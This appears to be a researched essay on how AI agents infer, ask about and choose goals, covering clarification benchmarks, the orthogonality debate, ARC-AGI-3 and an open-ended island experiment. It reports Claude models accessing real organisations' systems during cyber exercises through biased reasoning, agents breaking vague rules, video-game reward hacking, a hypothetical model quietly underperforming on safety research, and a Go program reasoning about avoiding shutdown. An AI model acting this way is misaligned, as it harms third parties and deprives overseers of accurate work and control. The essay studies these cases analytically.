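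In another 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 only 3%, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far fewer questions, so asking often is not enough.

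### Acting safely in the meantime

An agent can still avoid doing harm when it hasn't received an answer or hasn't thought to ask. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the rules were vague or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in all. They separately scored whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the rules, such as not opening files with passwords.

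With complete instructions, agents finished 77% of the jobs and kept to the rules in 99% of runs. When the goal was missing, they finished only 14%, though in some of the unfinished jobs they had sensibly stopped to ask, which counted as not finishing. When the rules were vague, agents still finished 72% of the jobs but kept to the rules in only 47% of runs. In one scheduling task, for example, the vague version forbade clearly secret material but described some tools for opening profiles as useful for submitting the schedule.

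When Huang and colleagues left the rules out, agents complied with them in 5% of runs. It is hard to blame the agents for breaking rules that nobody had stated. The result for vague rules is more worrying, because the agents had been warned that some things were off limits and rarely asked which.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with the same agent's results on the complete version of the task. They estimated that answers would have raised the share of runs that finished the job within the rules from 13% to 37% when the goal was missing, but only from 34% to 37% when the rules were vague.

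The harness affected the rate of asking more than the model did. With the same five models, agents asked in 27% of the incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three harnesses. A low rate of asking can therefore be due to the harness rather than the model. Moving from the harness OpenClaw to NullClaw also raised one DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

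### When the evidence contradicts the instructions

A more serious case happened outside any planned test of ambiguity. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The instructions therefore conflicted with a growing amount of evidence available to the models.

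One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the exercise, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but interpreted it differently while trying to finish a task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

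The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model checked at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

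Anthropic is judging its own models here, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently.

### What other people know and want

The request about the shop also involves another person's point of view. The owner believes that timed-out payments have failed, and an agent can help her only if it separates what she believes from what the records show. Psychologists test children's theory of mind with stories like the one about Mary and the mouldy Pringles. In the best-known story, from the 1980s, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

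Language models have done well on such stories for several years, but many researchers distrust the results. The models have read many versions of the story, so they may recognise its pattern without working out what Sally knows, and small changes to a story can make them fail. Matthew Riemer and colleagues titled a 2025 position paper, cited in *EnactToM* (2026), "Theory of mind benchmarks are broken for large language models". One response is to test models more broadly. In *CogToM* (2026), Tong, Yue and colleagues gave 22 models more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds. They found that performance varied widely and that even models such as GPT-5.1 had persistent weak spots.

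Another response is to make the model act on what it infers. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game in which two players each have a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "dough", "anchor", "salt" and "day". If each knows the other's profession, both should pick "salt", which relates to both professions. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should pick "anchor". If neither knows the other's profession, the neutral word "day" is the best choice.

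Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two situations, while most of the others did so only 20% to 30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. A typical mistake was to treat private knowledge as shared, such as by assuming that the sailor must know about the baker. When neither player knew anything, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. It also had an advantage because it had written the scenarios. Most of the other models were small, and no people played.

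*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models played games. In one game, an employee decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices and apparent expectations, so a good player had to think about what the program would predict. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 people. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model earned much less, but all three improved when prompted to predict the employer's move first, and GPT-4.1 then matched the people too.

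In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed 184 people. The conditions were not quite equal, because people had three or four seconds for each choice, while the models had a written record of the earlier rounds. The games also test whether a player can predict an opponent's next move, which is a narrower skill than understanding what a shop owner wants.

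### A fixed limit or an uneven skill?

One sentence in the prompt can make a large difference to how an AI system handles ambiguity, which would be unlikely if algorithms were incapable of handling it. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one set of 300 runs that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, and in another that the user was busy and should not be disturbed. The model asked 266 questions in the first set and 124 in the second, and it made more progress on the tasks when it asked more.

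Training also helps. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a fairly small model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and passed more of the tasks it had not seen. Training on either database queries or software also improved its questions about the other, so it had learned more than a list of things to ask in one field. Another trained system, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was necessary 84% of the time.

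The experiments use different tasks and seldom compare successive models, so it is harder to judge how fast the skill is improving. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after writing that the exercise was simulated, which in this case was true. On the tasks from Liu and colleagues, however, GPT-5.6 Sol lost as many points as several smaller models. Huang and colleagues did not test the newer GPT-6 Astra.

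The experiments on unclear requests compare each model with the same model under complete instructions, so they don't measure how well a person would do. A new employee who got the shop owner's message might well write a retry module that charges everybody twice. Of the studies here, only the games from Sohail and colleagues compare AI with people directly, and GPT-5 did at least as well as people in them.

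None of these requests is an ill-defined problem in Roitblat's sense, because each test has an answer key. Even when the shop owner doesn't know what she needs, the answer is in the records. If she had asked for "a better shop", she might have had no answer to a clarifying question, and asking it would only have started the search for one.

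## Must a general intelligence choose its own goals?

A shop owner who asks for "a better shop" leaves somebody else to decide what "better" means. Roitblat and Jaeger think a machine must be able to make decisions like that to count as generally intelligent. Others think it only has to be good at pursuing goals, wherever the goals come from. Some of the best-known remarks on the subject are only about having a goal, which is easy to confuse with choosing one.

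### Having a goal and choosing one

Roitblat's standard of generality includes finding and framing problems. He takes it from a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, that machines would eventually handle every kind of problem to which people had applied their minds.

Roitblat gives a 2024 study as one example of people doing part of this work for a machine. The study compared a language model's diagnoses with those of doctors, some of whom could consult the model. The researchers spent considerable time perfecting the model's prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes, and Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the prompt. But the doctors and the model had the same goal, a correct diagnosis. Writing a better prompt helped the model reach that goal, which is different from deciding that diagnosis was worth doing.

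Jaeger writes that whether an algorithm can reach AGI depends crucially on whether it can set its own goals. He accepts that a program can choose among tasks without direct human involvement, but says it always does so on behalf of a person or organisation. A survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), also says that truly general intelligence needs high-level goals to guide it when nobody is giving it instructions. But it counts other people's instructions among the sources of human goals, so a goal can come from somebody else and still guide a general intelligence.

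Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also ties intelligence to goals, but unlike Roitblat and Jaeger, he means having a goal rather than choosing one. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence". In 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called having a goal "a central part of the mind". When Patel asked what reward a general learning agent should have, Sutton answered that "the reward function is arbitrary". It might be winning for a chess player, he said, or something to do with nuts for a squirrel.

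Sutton also requires little for a system to have a goal. In a 2016 essay summarised by Matuschak in *Rich Sutton*, he says that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way helps an observer understand what it does. A chess program easily meets this standard, although it did not choose its goal of winning at chess.

Legg and Hutter leave the choice of goal out of their measure. They borrowed the idea of using rewards from animal testing. Experimenters can't tell a rat to get to the end of a maze, so they put food there. Legg and Hutter admit that this makes the results harder to interpret, because an animal that fails may have been unable to solve the task or may never have worked out what the task was. Either way, the experimenter doesn't test whether the rat could choose a better goal.

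### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. For example, a brilliant machine's only final goal could be to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible. If Bostrom is right, a machine can be highly intelligent without ever choosing its final goal or even questioning it.

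The thesis is only about what is possible, so developers' choices and training methods could still make some goals much more common than others in intelligent machines. It also relies on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which is roughly the ability to work out how to reach an end and doesn't include judging whether the end is worthwhile.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects this separation. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and that evolved intelligence therefore has built-in values. It concludes that a superintelligent machine devoted to paperclips is highly unrealistic.

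Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that an objection would have to show that a system can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. The evolutionary argument shows that organisms learned their skills while pursuing survival, but it doesn't rule out that other goals could have produced the same skills. Dung points out that engineers can train a system to excel at almost any scoring function, including a trivial one, as long as rewards aren't too rare. He leaves open whether this also holds for the wide range of real-world skills that a general intelligence needs. If only a few kinds of reward could produce those skills, the system's possible goals would be limited, but that wouldn't mean it had to choose among them.

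### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who use the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, often switch between two meanings of "intelligence". They examine a common argument that combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and concludes that such AI threatens humanity's existence.

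The premise about superintelligence concerns a machine that far exceeds people in virtually every intellectual activity. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so such a machine should be able to as well. Müller and Cannon call this kind of intelligence general intelligence. The premise about goals concerns only skill at reaching a goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. They accept each premise under its own meaning of "intelligence", but say the conclusion doesn't follow because the two meanings differ.

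They illustrate the difference with an adult who plays chess against a small child. The adult may let the child win, because the point was to enjoy an afternoon together, or may leave the board to deal with something more important. A chess program only searches for the best move. Their other example is an army, in which a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

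But these examples don't show anybody choosing a final goal. The general still wants to win the war, and a government probably gave her that goal. The adult gives up winning for the child's enjoyment. Both drop a subgoal when it stops serving something they care about more. This requires a broad view of the situation, but an agent with a fixed final goal could do it too.

Müller and Cannon have a better argument about where such a broad view would stop. They imagine a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about such machines expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that bribing its opponent might work, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this line arbitrary. If the program can think about its power supply as well as the board, they argue, it should also be able to ask whether winning is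 worth it.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that a superintelligent machine could certainly ask whether its goal is a good one, but would need a standard to judge the goal by.

Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips, and something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches. It judges these options by its current goal, so it chooses to keep that goal. Häggström concludes that such a machine would rarely or never change its final goal, however well it could reason about the alternatives.

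One exception is when the machine is threatened. In another of Häggström's stories, a more powerful AI orders the machine to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the other AI will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine uses its old goal to decide, and changes its final goal because obeying will lead to more paperclips.

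*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to distinguish two versions of the thesis. Under the strong version, in any environment, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The threat refutes this version, because an intelligent paperclip maker in that environment wouldn't keep its goal. The threat doesn't refute the weak version, under which almost any such combination is possible in at least some environment.

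As for the Go program, Häggström says that "accessible" thoughts can mean thoughts a machine can consider or thoughts it can accept as true. In the second sense, greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible, since it makes you less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. Dung makes a similar point about motives. A superintelligence might write excellent papers on ethics and answer correctly whenever someone asks what it ought to do, but have no wish to do it.

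Critics raised this objection with Müller and Cannon in an online discussion, saying that an agent can consider any claim without being motivated by it. Müller and Cannon replied that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, and that an agent might need some fixed goal to judge anything at all. They thus conceded a good deal to Häggström, though their reply doesn't show that an intelligent agent must have only one narrow goal.

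Häggström's position has a weakness too. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that something else was worthier than paperclips. Häggström answered that such a machine's goal would never have been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This reply lets anyone redescribe any change of goal as obedience to a deeper goal. Häggström admits that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

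He also accepts that his argument could fail if morality is objective, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover the moral truth, and knowing it makes that being act on it. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold. Dung adds that the link between knowing and acting is weaker than it sounds. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills, they can conclude that its judgement wasn't sincere, so their view doesn't rule out such a machine.

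### Where does the standard come from?

Häggström's argument applies to anyone who chooses a goal. Suppose the guest from the piano example decides to take up the piano herself, choosing it over learning Greek because she expects to enjoy it more. If she also chose enjoyment as her standard over another one, such as usefulness, she must have had some reason to prefer it, and we can ask where that reason came from.

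More generally, a person choosing a goal picks the goal g with the highest value V₀(g), where V₀ is her standard for judging goals. Either V₀ came from something other than her choice, such as her upbringing, or she chose it using a further standard, V₁. The same question then arises about V₁. Nobody can work through infinitely many standards before choosing a goal, so the chain ends in a standard she didn't choose or in a choice made for no reason, like a coin toss.

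She might avoid a chain by adjusting her values to fit one another. If practising the piano leaves no time for her friends, she may decide to play less, or realise that some of the friendships mean little to her. But she can only reason this way if she already has some values, such as caring about music and friendship. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) connects the orthogonality thesis with David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reasoning alone can never produce a passion.

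On this view, we choose goals mostly by finding out what we already care about, weighing those things against one another and working out what they require. Häggström suggests that our flexibility is partly confusion. We don't know what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try out different ways of life until one suits us. But he also compares a single-minded machine to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin, which suggests that having a fixed goal isn't a sign of wisdom.

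Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. The hunger striker makes this less convincing, since she puts a cause above eating even though she may still be hungry.

People's final goals can also change without any choice. A boy who practises the piano to please his father may come to love playing for its own sake, and go on playing after his father dies. Playing was a means and has become an end, but he never compared the two and chose one. Häggström's machine would resist such a change if it predicted it, but people often don't predict these changes, and a learning machine might not either.

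No human being would have general intelligence if it required choosing one's final goals without relying on anything unchosen, so Roitblat and Jaeger can't mean that. A more reasonable requirement is that an intelligent agent can revise its goals in light of its other values and what it learns. The regress doesn't prevent a machine from doing this if it starts with more than one value. Jaeger would answer that a person's starting values are really her own because she has to keep herself alive, but this claim about the origin of her values doesn't address how well she can reason with them.

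### Would choosing subgoals be enough?

Roli and colleagues distinguish three problems for a general AI: choosing a suitable measure of success for a task, picking worthwhile tasks out of many irrelevant ones, and defining what is worthwhile. A system with an assigned final goal could deal with the first two. If a company tells it to reduce deaths from malaria, it can decide to work on mosquito nets and to measure the share of children who sleep under one. It would need a final goal of its own only to define what is worthwhile.

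Machines already learn to value intermediate steps. Sutton explained to Patel how a chess program does this when the reward comes only at the end of the game. The program learns to predict its chance of winning. If taking a piece raises this prediction from 50% to 60%, the rise acts as a reward for the move. Sutton thinks that someone who spends ten years building a company learns from progress in much the same way.

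A harder kind of subgoal means giving up one approach for another. Roitblat borrows an example from the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, in which somebody gropes for a diamond in a huge dark room, then decides to look for the light switch instead. He says current models can use either strategy but can't switch between them unless their designers built in both. The mathematical work of 2026 counts against this. When Claude made no headway on the Riemann hypothesis, it pursued a lower bound that Sumner hadn't asked for, and its designers hadn't given it a choice between those two problems.

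Interpreting a vague goal can take as much judgement as choosing one. An assistant whose final goal is to help the shop owner in ways she would approve of still has to decide whether a better shop would have lower prices, longer opening hours or happier staff. It can look for evidence of what she cares about. If she has no settled view, it can help her form one by describing what each kind of shop would be like. The assistant does all this for a final goal it didn't choose, and this kind of work covers most of the ill-defined problems that Roitblat says a general intelligence should be able to handle.

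Some evidence from patients suggests that people can still solve problems when they no longer set themselves goals. In 1989 the neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described eight patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The patients had lost much of their drive but kept their intellect. We wouldn't say that such a patient had stopped being intelligent because other people now had to suggest what he should do. But he acquired his abilities when he still had goals of his own, so the cases don't show that a system could learn those abilities without having its own goals.

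### Systems designed to have no goals

Some researchers want to build highly capable AI that doesn't pursue goals in the world. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed one such design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories that might explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Scientist AI would help scientists do research, and it could estimate whether an action proposed by an AI agent would do harm, so that people or software could block it.

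Suppose somebody asks it whether the leak in the ceiling will stop when the rain does. It gives a probability of 0.8 to a hole in the roof and 0.2 to a burst pipe. If the hole is to blame, the chance that the leak will stop is 0.9, and if the pipe is to blame, it is 0.1. The answer is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The system has no stake in whether the ceiling stays dry, and it would give the same answer even if the person wanted the leak to continue.

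One objection is that solving hard problems requires setting subgoals, which looks like the beginning of agency. A system that answers difficult questions can't check every theory, so it has to decide which theories to develop, which calculations to run and which experiments to recommend.

But choosing what to calculate is different from trying to change the world. A system can drop an unpromising line of thought to give a more accurate answer, and have no goal left once it has answered. Recommending experiments is a harder case, because recommendations affect what people do. If engineers rewarded the system for the results of its recommendations, they would be training it to influence people. To avoid this, they would have to reward accuracy and let somebody else choose the experiments, which might make the system slower or less useful than an agent.

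Sutton would probably deny that such a system is intelligent. He told Patel that predicting the next word isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world. He also said that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, but he accepts that predictions about events can turn out right or wrong. Scientist AI would therefore have a standard of success but no goal in Sutton's sense. If it could answer hard scientific questions as well as an agent can, that would show that a system can be very capable without having such a goal, let alone choosing one.

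### Unintended goals and chosen goals

Jaeger's claim that a machine's goals always come from outside could mean that some person decided on them, or only that they have causes outside the machine. Calderonio defends a similar claim with a thought experiment about an automated car factory that needs a person only to press the start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute out of other parts. Calderonio says they haven't decided anything, because their program provided for such adjustments from the beginning, and nothing would have happened if nobody had pressed the button.

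The need for someone to press the button shows less than he thinks, because how something is started doesn't determine whether it has its own goals. A composer may need an alarm clock to get out of bed, but she still decides what to write that morning. The factory has no goals of its own because people built it to make cars, and that would be true even if it started itself.

Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. Dung describes video-game systems that learned to collect rewards without playing the game properly, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. The designers wanted the systems to play well, but the scoring rule they wrote rewarded this behaviour instead.

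A language model could pick up an unintended tendency in a similar way. For example, it might do worse work on safety research than on other research, without disclosing this, although its developers never asked for it. If "imposed from outside" means that somebody chose the goal, the video-game systems show that Jaeger's claim is false. If it means only that the goal has outside causes, the claim may be true, but it also applies to people, who don't choose their genes or parents.

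An unintended tendency still isn't a chosen goal. A woman may grow up interrupting everyone at dinner without having been taught to or deciding to. It becomes a choice if she notices the habit, considers stopping and carries on because she thinks her family would otherwise never let her speak. She has then compared alternatives by some standard, and would have stopped if the comparison had favored stopping.

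We can ask the same of a machine. A model that does poor work because it judges the work harmful has made a choice of some kind, even if its standard of harm came from training, but a model has chosen nothing if training just happened to weaken its performance on that topic. The model's explanation isn't enough to tell these cases apart, since it can give a plausible reason that had no effect on what it did. Experimenters would have to change the supposed reason, for instance by giving the model good evidence that the research will protect people, and see whether the work improves. Even if it did, the model might only have applied an old value to a new case, rather than adopting a new final goal.

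## What do AI systems do when nobody tells them the goal?

In 2026 researchers ran two kinds of tests in which AI systems weren't told the goal. In one, the systems played new games and had to work out what counted as winning. In the other, they had free time and had to decide what to do with it, with no right answer to discover. By September the best model could find the hidden goals of new games and reach them in fewer moves than a typical person. The free-time results are harder to interpret, because an experimenter can hardly start an AI system without hinting at what it should do.

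### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of hundreds of turn-based computer games. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, released it in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), designers made each game by hand and gave the player "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". In one game, the player clicks on spots that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts, and has to discover what each spot does and which arrangement of the parts completes the level. The levels get harder, and what the player learns on the early ones helps with the later ones.

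Every level in the ARC Prize games has an objective that its designer chose, so the games test whether a system can infer a goal and don't let it adopt its own. ARC Prize, however, says the games reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear".

Before the launch, about 500 members of the public played the games. For each level, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions used by the players who finished it. An AI system's score depends on how its own number of actions compares with this median. If the median for a level is 40 actions, a program that clicks at random might finish it in 4,000, learning almost nothing from each click, and would get very little credit.

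When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people scored 100% and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%. The Decoder reported that by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the better harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games, because it thought the systems would need to explore much more. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

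The comparison counts only actions, though, and a model can do a great deal of computing between actions. ARC Prize paid its human players a fee for each 90-minute session, plus five dollars for each game they completed. They got through about nine games per session, so they had good reason to click quickly and see what happened, and no financial reason to save moves. On the other hand, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, which makes it harder to beat.

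Astra kept a compact record of each game in a shorthand it made up while playing, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Other entries listed what each control did and the order in which to use the controls. In a third harness, which let it run its own programs, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game. It added rules for combat when it met guards, wrote another program to predict the guards' patrols, and checked the predictions against what it saw.

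### One model, two scores

ARC Prize uses its standard harness for every company's models. With this harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, like a person who has a notebook but no other memory of the game. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features OpenAI built for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

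Astra was the same model in both harnesses, so a difference in its ability to recognise a goal can't explain the 37-point gap. It lost those points mostly because it could not build on its earlier work. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra rose from 35.2% in the standard harness to 96.7% with the provider adapter, so keeping a fuller record of the game probably helped as well as keeping the reasoning.

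An earlier model had shown the same pattern. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could retain its reasoning and condense its conversations. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under the official conditions. Some of the failures from earlier in the year must therefore have been failures of memory. Memory doesn't explain all of them, because scores under the standard conditions also rose enormously between March and September.

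ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and reports both scores. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models with one another, but the provider adapter seems more suitable for comparing them with people, since the human players also kept their memories between moves.

Several other models have caught up since. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November 2026. Under standard conditions, the scores are lower and the order changes. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% without one. Many smaller or cheaper models still can't play. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%, and Meta's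 Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%.

A good harness can make up for some of that. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available Chinese model that runs on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files it can consult later. Nobody trained the model on the test games. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition, far above the leading commercial models' scores in the spring.

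The organisers don't claim that Astra is an AGI. They point out that the games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and the goals are "closed-ended". In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". The scores are consistent with his view, since the games include no open-ended tasks. But the results do refute the stronger sceptical claim that a program can't pursue a goal until somebody states it. ARC Prize is preparing a successor for early 2027, which Faisal says will require players to come up with new ideas.

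### Curiosity as a formula

A system playing a game with a hidden goal can detect when it has won, but a system without any goal needs some other basis for choosing its actions. Engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed programs with artificial curiosity.

One way to do it is to reward a robot for getting better at predicting what will happen. If E is the average error of its predictions about some activity, the reward for a period of practice is

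r = E(before) − E(after)

Suppose the robot pushes a ball around for a while and its prediction error falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Its reward is the decrease, 0.2. If it watches static on a television, it can't learn to predict the next picture, so its error stays at 0.9 and it gets no reward. Once it can predict the ball almost perfectly, the ball stops producing rewards too, and the robot does better by moving on to something else. A cruder formula, which rewards the robot for the error itself, would keep it watching static indefinitely.

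Researchers call systems that generate, select and practise their own goals autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An autotelic robot might decide to practise stacking blocks this morning and throwing this afternoon. But Cloos, Norelli and colleagues point out in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) that an engineer still wrote the formula that defines progress. The robot therefore chose which skills to practise, but not the overall aim of learning.

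More recent systems use a language model in place of the formula. Voyager, for example, explores the video game Minecraft by prompting a language model to propose suitable next tasks. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting. Cloos and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if nobody asked for proposals.

### Thirty hours on an island

Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a body on a simulated island through a harness designed for programming. The island had platforms of various heights, the tallest of which was called the Spire, and it contained twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received a list of the position, size and colour of everything on the island, but no pictures. It could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. It had to discover for itself that the rock produced new cubes if it landed hard enough.

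Thirteen copies of the agent each spent 30 hours alone on the island. Every hour the harness restarted the model with an empty context and put all the objects back where they had been. Only the agent's own files survived, including a diary, a file of things it had learned and any programs it had written.

The instructions gave the agent no task. They named it Eko and described it as "a being living in your world". A separate file described its character: "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Each session opened with the message "Begin". Whenever the model stopped, the harness sent another message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

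The ninth agent tried to climb the Spire in its first hour and failed. It had noted as a fact that it couldn't set the rock down, but it later tried again from higher up and managed it. It then stacked cubes on the rock, using it as a step, and reached the top. In its fourth hour it spelled its name in 31 cubes. In its fifth it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, and built a heart out of cubes as "a memorial to the lost Ring". Later it hung the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. From the fifteenth hour on it laid out a new pattern on the ground every hour, including a sundial, a star and the constellation Orion.

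The other agents did different things, even though they all began with the same model, files and island. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire. Four built towers at least ten cubes high. The twelfth agent never stepped onto a raised platform and spent nearly all its time drawing with cubes. At the start of a session, it would look through its list of finished figures and pick something new, such as an hourglass, or a sailboat to go with an earlier anchor. Some agents also spent stretches doing nothing and answered each request to continue with a single full stop.

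Cloos and colleagues argue that much of this behavior meets the usual criteria for play in animals and people. The agents made up rules and obstacles, returned to the same activities in new forms, treated objects as if they were other things, and pursued goals that served no further purpose. The researchers make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed themselves.

An agent's cheerful commentary is poor evidence of play, because language models learn to write the way people write about things they enjoy. Its actions are better evidence. The tenth agent recorded a juggling marathon of 50 throws and catches, then checked the timing and realised that the cube had never really been in the air. It cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. No score depended on this, and nobody on the island would have objected to the old record. We would expect this from an agent that treats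 its own rules as binding, although a model trained to check its work might do the same out of habit.

### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues tested whether thirty hours of make-work had made the agents more capable. They gave each agent four tasks on a fresh copy of the island, with an hour for each, and gave the same tasks to thirteen new agents that had never been on the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
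|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two (most: 16) | 2 of 13 built more than two (most: 6) |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two five-cube towers. To build a third, an agent has to throw the rock, which makes more cubes. Almost all the experienced agents had learned this.

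Nobody retrained the model between the 30 hours and the tests, so whatever the agents had learned must have been in their files. To check this, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the rock's special property from the second agent's notes and ran that agent five more times on each task. On average it built two towers instead of six, and it did as well as before on the other three tasks.

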